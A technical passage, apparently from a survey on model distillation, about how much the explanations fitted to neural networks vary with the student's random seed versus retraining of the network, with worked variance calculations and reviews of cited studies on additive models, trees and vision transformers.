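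The disagreement should be smaller for students of a network, because exact probabilities are far less noisy than real outcomes. Tan and colleagues' two similar sets of curves are consistent with this. But exact labels do not determine how an algorithm divides an effect between correlated features, or whether it draws a curve or a step. Fitting two kinds of additive student to the same network is an easy way to check both choices.

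### Seeds and concurvity in neural additive models

An additive model can also use a small neural network for each curve. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues introduced this approach in *Neural Additive Models*. Such a model has no fixed basis and starts from random weights, so the seed affects its curves even if the data stay the same.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, studied this variation in models trained on real and simulated data, without a teacher. They attribute much of it to concurvity, which means that some combination of curves, not all zero, adds up to a constant on the data:

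$$c_0+\sum_i g_i(x_i)=0.$$

Any multiple of that combination can be added to the model without changing its predictions. A table of ordinary correlations between features may not reveal the problem. In one of their simulations, $x_1$ was normally distributed and $x_2$ was its absolute value, so the two had zero correlation. The outcome was $x_2$, which the model could compute from either feature, and the contributions of the two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

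The linear example suggests why the seed matters even when the features are not perfect copies. Gradient descent learns the sum of the slopes for income and rent 199 times as fast as it learns their difference. If both slopes start at zero, their sum has reached 99% of its final value when they are about 0.51 and 0.48. Stopping there reduces accuracy only slightly, but if the slopes start at random values instead, almost all of their initial difference remains.

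As a remedy, Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, equal to a chosen weight times the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features. They trained models of California house prices from 60 random seeds with and without the penalty. Without it, the importance of strongly correlated features varied widely between seeds, and the curves for households and population largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made the importances more consistent and reduced both curves to small effects. It also raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

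The penalty encourages the model to select one feature from a correlated pair, which partly restores the behaviour of a tree. When the two features were identical, the model used one or the other, depending on the seed. With a correlation of 0.9, it usually picked the right one. The penalty also split the importances of latitude and longitude into two separate groups across seeds.

The penalty can also make a student misrepresent the network it copies. If a network computes $x_1+x_2$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.99, their contributions are equally correlated, and a strongly penalized student could drop one feature while losing only 0.5% of the variance. Its explanation would then be wrong, because the network uses both features equally. Using more pseudo-samples or plotting the combined effect seems safer unless the analyst has a reason to prefer one feature.

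### A scorecard for a vision transformer

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest measurement of refits with a large neural teacher. It explains how a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, decides whether an image belongs to one class, such as "school bus". The student first learns to divide images into recurring groups of patches, such as wheels or rows of windows. A scorecard then gives a group a fixed number of points if it covers enough of the image, and assigns the image to the class if the total is high enough. The scorecard is therefore an additive student whose curves are single steps.

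Tredowicz and colleagues used the same pretrained network, with frozen weights, as the teacher in every run. They stored its internal representations of the image patches once, before fitting any student. The seeds affected only the fitting, so the differences between runs are fitting variance. The runs also shared a pool of training images, so they do not show the effect of a fresh pseudo-sample.

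| Class | Fidelity with each of three seeds | Overlap of positive regions | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 99.4%, 99.5%, 98.8% | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| School bus | 99.8%, 99.7%, 97.2% | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Fidelity here gives equal weight to images that the network accepts and images that it rejects. The positive region is the part of an image that counts as evidence for the class, and the overlap is the Jaccard coefficient of the positive regions from two seeds. For regions of equal size, an overlap of 0.55 means they share 71% of their area, and 0.75 means 86%. The school-bus students overlapped more even though their fidelity varied more. Their low value of 97.2% amounts to disagreeing with the network on about three of the 56 test images that it accepted as buses.

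Runs with different seeds divided a school bus into similar parts, but were less consistent for a beagle. One run had a group for the muzzle with no counterpart in another, and the run with the lowest fidelity had a positive group that also included specks of grass.

These figures describe the groups and a more flexible student that takes them as input, before the scorecard replaces that student. The student was almost additive, since a sum of separate group effects explained 99.97% of the variation in its score when groups were switched on and off. The overlap does not show whether the final scorecards assign the same points or use the same thresholds. For example, two scorecards could mark much the same parts of a bus but give the wheels different weights.

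## Separating the student's variance from the network's

Tredowicz and colleagues kept their network fixed, but a bank that retrains its network every year has a second source of change. The new network may treat income and rent differently than the old one did, and a faithful student should then change too. The difference between this year's tree and last year's therefore combines changes from both sources.

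For any number that summarizes a student, such as the slope for rent in an additive model, the law of total variance separates the two exactly. If $Z$ is the number and $F$ the network,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z)=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Z\mid F)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Z\mid F]\big).$$

The first term is the fitting variance. The second is the network variance, which is the variance among the networks' average students. The same law splits the network variance into a part due to the training seed and a part due to the training data. A bank needs only the seed part if it retrains on unchanged records, but it needs both parts if it also collects new records.

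### A nested experiment

To estimate the two terms, an analyst trains $I$ networks and fits $J$ students to each. Let $Z_{ij}$ be the result for student $j$ of network $i$, $\bar Z_i$ the average for network $i$, and $\bar Z$ the overall average. Then

$$s_{\text{fit}}^2=\frac{1}{I(J-1)}\sum_{i,j}(Z_{ij}-\bar Z_i)^2,\qquad s_{\text{avg}}^2=\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_i(\bar Z_i-\bar Z)^2.$$

The first quantity estimates the fitting variance. The second overestimates the network variance, because an average of $J$ students still contains $1/J$ of the fitting variance. The corrected estimate is

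$$\hat\sigma_{\text{net}}^2=s_{\text{avg}}^2-\frac{s_{\text{fit}}^2}{J}.$$

Suppose the fitting variance of the slope for rent is 0.04, the network variance is 0.01, and each network has 20 students. The raw variance of the averages is then about $0.01+0.04/20=0.012$, and the correction removes the extra 0.002. With two students per network, the raw variance would be 0.03, three times the true value. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative if the network variance is small, and analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero.

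Published variance shares sometimes omit the correction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) evaluates four versions of a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, with three training seeds per version. It divides the raw variance of the version averages by the total, and notes that the result is not equivalent to an intraclass correlation (the share calculated from the true variance components). The difference is large with so few seeds. In the example above, three students per network would give a raw network share of 37%, although the true share is 20%. On two of the benchmark's standard scores, the study's versions accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance, which seed noise alone could produce.

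Ten networks give only a rough estimate of the network variance, however many students the analyst fits to each. If the raw variance of ten averages is 0.012 and the averages are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the network variance runs from about 0.004 to 0.038. With 50 networks, it runs from 0.006 to 0.017.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, work out how to divide a budget between networks and repeats. They study methods that make a trained network forget part of its training data, but the arithmetic is the same. The overall average has a variance of $(\sigma_{\text{net}}^2+\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2/J)/I$, and the number of repeats that minimizes it for a given budget is

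$$J^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{net}}^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{fit}}}},$$

where $c_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training a network and $c_{\text{fit}}$ the cost of fitting a student. If training costs 100 times as much as a refit, the example gives $\sqrt{4\times100}=20$ refits per network. The table shows three ways to spend roughly the cost of 6,000 refits.

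| Networks | Students of each | Variance of the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.00024 |
| 59 | 1 | 0.00085 |
| 1 | 5,900 | 0.010 |

The last row is the usual practice of refitting students to one network. It describes that network very precisely, but no number of refits can show what another network would have done. (The rule is for estimating the average. For estimating the network variance itself, about 30 refits per network would be best here, though 20 does almost as well.)

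Every student should have its own pseudo-sample. If the analyst reuses one pseudo-sample across all the networks, the students share part of the sampling error, and the correction subtracts too much. If the networks were trained on different data, the analyst should still generate every pseudo-sample from the same set of records, because otherwise a change in the inputs would count as a change in the network.

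### What a larger pseudo-sample removes

Suppose the analyst now makes every pseudo-sample 100 times as large. For an additive student with a fixed basis, the fitting variance of a slope falls as $1/n$, from 0.04 to 0.0004. If the network variance stays the same, the total variance falls from 0.05 to about 0.0104. The standard deviation only falls by about half, from 0.22 to 0.10, and further queries would barely reduce it.

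The variance of other summaries shrinks at different rates. When the network is smooth, the error in a tree's threshold shrinks like $1/n^{1/3}$, so the threshold's variance shrinks like $1/n^{2/3}$. The same hundredfold increase in $n$ would then reduce a fitting variance of 0.04 to 0.0019.

Randomness in the teacher's outputs also counts as fitting variance, because the teacher stays the same. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, added noise to the outputs of models that predict Boston house prices and distilled 1,000 students at each noise level. The variance among linear students grew in proportion to the noise, and the variance among neural students grew faster. Averaging $k$ outputs for the same input divides the noise variance by $k$. But if queries are the main constraint, it is better to query $k$ new inputs than to query one input $k$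 times, because new inputs also reduce the variation that comes from the choice of inputs.

### Comparing trees within and between networks

Trees have no average, so the formula has to be based on differences between pairs of trees instead. For numbers, the variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. In the example, the average squared difference is 0.08 between two students of the same network and 0.10 between two students of different networks. Half the difference between these two values is the network variance, 0.01.

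An analyst can do the same with trees, using any of the tree distances described earlier. The average distance between students of different networks, minus the average distance between students of the same network, measures the effect of changing the network. Since this difference uses only pairs of distinct students, it needs no correction for $J$.

For example, suppose income is at the root of 90% of one network's students and 60% of another's, and rent is at the root of the rest. Two students of the first network disagree about the root 18% of the time and two students of the second 48%, which averages 33%. Two students of different networks disagree 42% of the time, so changing the network adds 9 percentage points of disagreement. When the distance only records whether two structures match, this excess can be negative only through sampling error. With some graded distances, it can be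 negative even without sampling error. For error bars, the analyst should resample whole networks together with all their students.

The $1/n$ law can fail badly for tree structure. Suppose income is the better root split by 0.001 for half of all retrained networks, and rent is better by 0.001 for the other half, with the usual standard deviation of 0.5. At 1,000 points, trees distilled from either kind of network have income and rent at the root almost equally often, so nearly all the disagreement is fitting variation. At ten million points, trees distilled from the same network consistently have the same root, but it is income for half the networks and rent for the other half. Two analysts who each train their own network disagree about the root 50% of the time in both cases, so the larger pseudo-sample has turned fitting variation into network variation without reducing the total.

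### Leaf and structural regret

Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, divides a tree's variation in a different way. The prediction for one person can change because the average in that person's leaf changes, or because a new tree sends the person to a different kind of leaf. Cavus calls the two parts leaf regret and structural regret. If a leaf holds $n_L$ cases and the true probability there is $p$, its leaf regret is

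$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n_L},$$

or 0.0016 for 100 cases and a probability of 0.2.

To measure both parts, Cavus fitted a logistic regression to each of three credit data sets, used its probabilities to draw 200 new sets of class labels for the same people, and grew a tree on each set. Structural regret, which comes from changes in the tree's structure, was 7 to 15 times as large as leaf regret, which comes from noise in the leaf averages.

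The experiment used no neural network or generated inputs, and its only randomness comes from the labels. The logistic regression acts much like a fixed teacher that returns randomly drawn classes, so the experiment measures part of the fitting variance and none of the network variance. If the student were fitted to a network's exact probabilities, both parts should be smaller, and their ratio could be quite different.

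Cavus also counts the noise in the leaves twice. Cavus defines structural regret as the variance of the whole prediction over random trees, which already includes this noise, and then adds leaf regret to obtain the total. The suggested estimator, which grows trees on bootstrap samples, includes the leaf noise too. Structural regret should instead be the variance of each leaf's expected value. This correction would lower the ratios by only about one, to between 6 and 14, so the main finding still holds. The double count adds at most 14%, so it would be hard to notice in the plots that Cavus offers as confirmation.

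### A stopping rule for random forests

The splitting test of Zhou and colleagues controls only the fitting variance, but in the same 2018 paper they also use the teacher's uncertainty to decide how deep a tree should be. If the teacher's predictions within a node vary no more than they would by chance if it were trained on another sample, a further split describes noise.

A random forest provides the necessary estimate at little extra cost, because each of its trees saw a different random subsample of the records. For every training record, a method called the infinitesimal jackknife calculates the covariance, across trees, between a tree's prediction and whether its subsample included that record. The sum of the squared covariances estimates how much the forest's prediction would vary with new training data. A second term allows for the limited number of trees. (The printed formulas also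 multiply the sum by the square of the subsample size divided by the number of records. This would overstate the variance 40-fold in the simulation below, where the high power suggests that the software did not do it.)

The test of a node then has four steps:

1. Generate ten points inside the node and collect the forest's predictions for them.
2. Subtract the average prediction from each.
3. Compare the remaining differences with their estimated covariance, which gives a chi-squared statistic and a p-value.
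4. Repeat with ten sets of points and average the p-values.

If the average is large, the forest may be constant within the node, so further splits could mislead. Zhou and colleagues use ten degrees of freedom for the statistic, but subtracting the average leaves nine, so the test's actual error rate is about 3% rather than the nominal 5%.

They tested the rule on 500 simulated data sets of 1,000 records each. The outcome was −1 or +1 depending on whether the first of two features exceeded 0.5, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each forest had 10,000 trees, each trained on 200 records. At a threshold of 0.05, the rule allowed the correct root split in all but three data sets, a power of 0.994, and allowed no further splits.

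This was an easy case, since the step was twice the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the p-values also makes the rule very conservative. If the ten p-values were independent, a node without signal would average below 0.05 less than once in a billion tests. The p-values are dependent because they share a forest, but the rule could still miss a weak real signal. On the depression questionnaire and the reoffending data, the trees reached their maximum depth before the p-values became large, so the rule never stopped them.

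To use the rule on a neural network, an analyst needs predictions that are approximately normal over repeated training samples and an estimate of their covariance. Zhou and colleagues write that they know of few such results for other kinds of teacher. A single network is fit once to one data set, so it has no collection of subsamples from which to estimate the covariance. Its predictions also may not be normal, since training from different random weights can produce quite different solutions.

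Even for a forest, the rule provides less information than a nested experiment would. A small p-value shows that the predictions in a node vary more than chance would explain, but a forest trained on different records could still lead to a different split there. Zhou and colleagues left that problem for later work.

### Substitutes for the forest's variance estimate

An analyst can estimate a network's variance by retraining it. The table gives the approximate resources this requires for a data set of 1,000 records.

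| Method | Networks to train | Variation it captures |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same data | 10–100 | seed only |
| Bootstrap with new seeds | about 100 | data and seed |
| Jackknife, one record left out | 1,000 | data, with seed noise magnified about 1,000 times |
| Jackknife, ten groups | 10 | data, with seed noise magnified about 8 times |
| Averaged networks on subsamples | hundreds or more | data, for the averaged teacher |

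The most direct option is to retrain the network on bootstrap samples of the records and compare the predictions. A ten-point version of the stopping rule needs at least ten networks to calculate its statistic and many more for a stable result. Each bootstrap sample also leaves out about 37% of the records, so a flexible network may vary more than it would on new samples.

The jackknife is a poor choice for networks. It leaves out one record at a time and multiplies the tiny resulting changes by a large factor to estimate the total variance. If each retraining also adds seed noise, the same factor multiplies that noise. Fixing the seed helps only partly, because removing a record changes the order in which training uses the rest.

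*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) fits a linear surrogate to the predictions for altered versions of one image, and draws those predictions at random from an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. If a different network labels each input, the differences between networks average out as the pseudo-sample grows. For example, if the slope for rent is 0 in half the networks and 1 in the other half, a large mixed pseudo-sample gives a slope of about 0.5 every time. The analyst should therefore label each whole pseudo-sample with a single network.

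The last row of the table is most similar to the forest. If the teacher is an average of many networks, each trained on a random subsample, the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate its variance in the same way. However, the simulation above used 10,000 trees to make that estimate stable, and training 10,000 networks is rarely practical.

### How much networks differ

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much one patient's predicted risk changes when a model is retrained. They trained each model 100 times per condition, changing either only the seed or the training data. The table gives the average width of the central 95% of predictions for simulated patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5.

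| Model | Training records | New seed only | New training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | 500 | 0.137 | 0.491 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 5,000 | 0.093 | 0.154 |
| Logistic regression, random optimizer | 500 | 0.083 | 0.240 |
| Logistic regression, random optimizer | 5,000 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| Logistic regression, deterministic optimizer | 500 | 0 | 0.260 |
| Logistic regression, deterministic optimizer | 5,000 | 0 | 0.081 |

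This barely showed in the network's accuracy, which averaged between 73% and 74.1% in all four conditions, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

For the network with 500 records, squaring the widths gives a seed variance that is only 8% of the variance with new data, so Miller and Blume overstate the variation from seeds when they describe it as comparable to the variation from new data. With 5,000 records the figure rises to 36%, because more data reduced the variation between samples much faster than the variation between seeds. Some of the seed variation must come from the optimizer rather than the flexibility of networks, which Miller and Blume also emphasize, because with 5,000 records the randomly optimized logistic regression varied more across seeds than the network did.

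They found the same general pattern in records of heart-attack patients, where networks varied more than logistic regression. A perfectly faithful student would reproduce all of this variation, and a larger pseudo-sample would not reduce it.

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) also found, over 50 runs on each of four data sets, that test performance varied much more when the data changed than when the training seed changed. Across seeds, feed-forward networks mostly varied significantly more than tree ensembles, and random forests varied least. Results for students of retrained forests may therefore overstate the stability of students of retrained networks.

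A bank that keeps the network with the best test accuracy from many training runs still has an arbitrary network, and so an arbitrary explanation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that changing only the seed could change a network's test accuracy by more than one percentage point. The average was 94.42%, and the best seeds exceeded 95%, but those networks were no more accurate than the others on unseen data.

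### Experiments that vary both the network and the explanation

No published experiment appears to have trained several neural networks and fitted several trees, rule lists or additive students to each. Bastani and colleagues extracted one tree from each of ten networks, so differences among the trees could come from the networks or from the extraction. Tredowicz and colleagues compared two students of the same vision transformer. Within the image areas that both students counted as evidence, 73% of the pixels for beagles and 87% for school buses lay in matching groups. Without a second transformer, this variation cannot be compared with the effect of retraining the network.

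The closest evidence concerns other kinds of explanation. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features, and its usual software estimates this division by random sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, changed either the model's seed or the explainer's seed, five times each, on four tabular data sets. Their models included two kinds of neural network as well as trees and forests. Retraining generally changed the explanation more than the explainer's sampling did on the data sets with 392 and 988 records, but less on the two with about 45,000.

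This reversal makes sense, because more training data bring the models closer together, while the explainer used 100 background records in every case. In distillation the analyst chooses the size of the pseudo-sample, so which source of variance is larger depends partly on that choice. Hwang and colleagues changed one seed at a time and did not combine every model with every explainer seed. Their software also did not fully control the randomness inside the explainer, so the design does not provide separate estimates of the two variance components.

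*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) made a similar comparison for networks that analyse how students use online courses. For 100 students in each of four courses, it compared the explanations of five networks with different starting weights, and those from five runs of the explainer with different seeds on a single network. The explanations differed considerably between networks but only slightly between runs. In one case, the time spent watching videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.00 for one network and 0.34 for another.

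Lanyon and colleagues ran a full nested experiment with neural networks, but for unlearning rather than distillation. They trained 75 image classifiers for each data set and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. The network's share of the variance depended strongly on the method and the measure. For accuracy on the classes the network was meant to retain, that share averaged 24% for one random method and 54% for another.

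Results can still vary widely across networks when the student uses a fixed seed or an exact tree. Their deterministic methods have zero fitting variance, yet for one of them, accuracy on the class to be forgotten had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across networks.

### Explaining an average of networks

Distilling the average output of several networks can reduce the seed part of the network variance. Suppose 0.004 of the earlier network variance of 0.01 comes from seeds and 0.006 from data. For an additive student with a fixed basis, averaging 20 networks trained on the same records reduces the 0.004 to 0.0002 and leaves the 0.006 unchanged. Zhou and colleagues' remark that only more training data reduces uncertainty in the teacher therefore holds for the data part but not the seed part.

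Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, calculate how many models are enough. They train each one with its own seed on a random subsample of the records. For a single input and outputs between 0 and 1, two such averages differ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\delta$ if the number of models is at least

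$$V=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(4v^2+\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right),$$

where $v^2$ is the variance of one model's prediction over seeds and subsamples. In the worst case $v^2$ is 0.25, and 320 models are enough to keep the chance of a difference of 0.1 below 10%. If $v^2$ is only 0.01, 32 are enough.

A test of the worst-case number used a small network trained on 100 simulated records. Without averaging, about 75% of pairs of seeds gave predictions for one test case that differed by more than 0.1. With 320 networks in each average, no pair did. The method works, but the analyst has to train 320 networks and run all of them to label each generated input.

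The averaged network is also a different teacher from the individual networks. Suppose half of all seeds give a network that relies on income and half give one that relies on rent. A student of the average will use both features on every repetition. If the bank's actual network uses only income, the student gives a stable but incorrect explanation of the model that decides the loans. The averaged network might also approve an applicant whom the bank's network refuses.

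Averaging is right if the bank uses the average to make decisions, or if the aim is to learn what its records and training method generally lead to. An auditor of a single deployed network should distil that network and accept that its replacement may need a new explanation. The auditor can still compare the resulting students with students of the average. If a split recurs in every student refitted to the deployed network but never appears in students of the average, it probably reflects an accident of that network's training, and the bank should not expect it to survive the next retraining.
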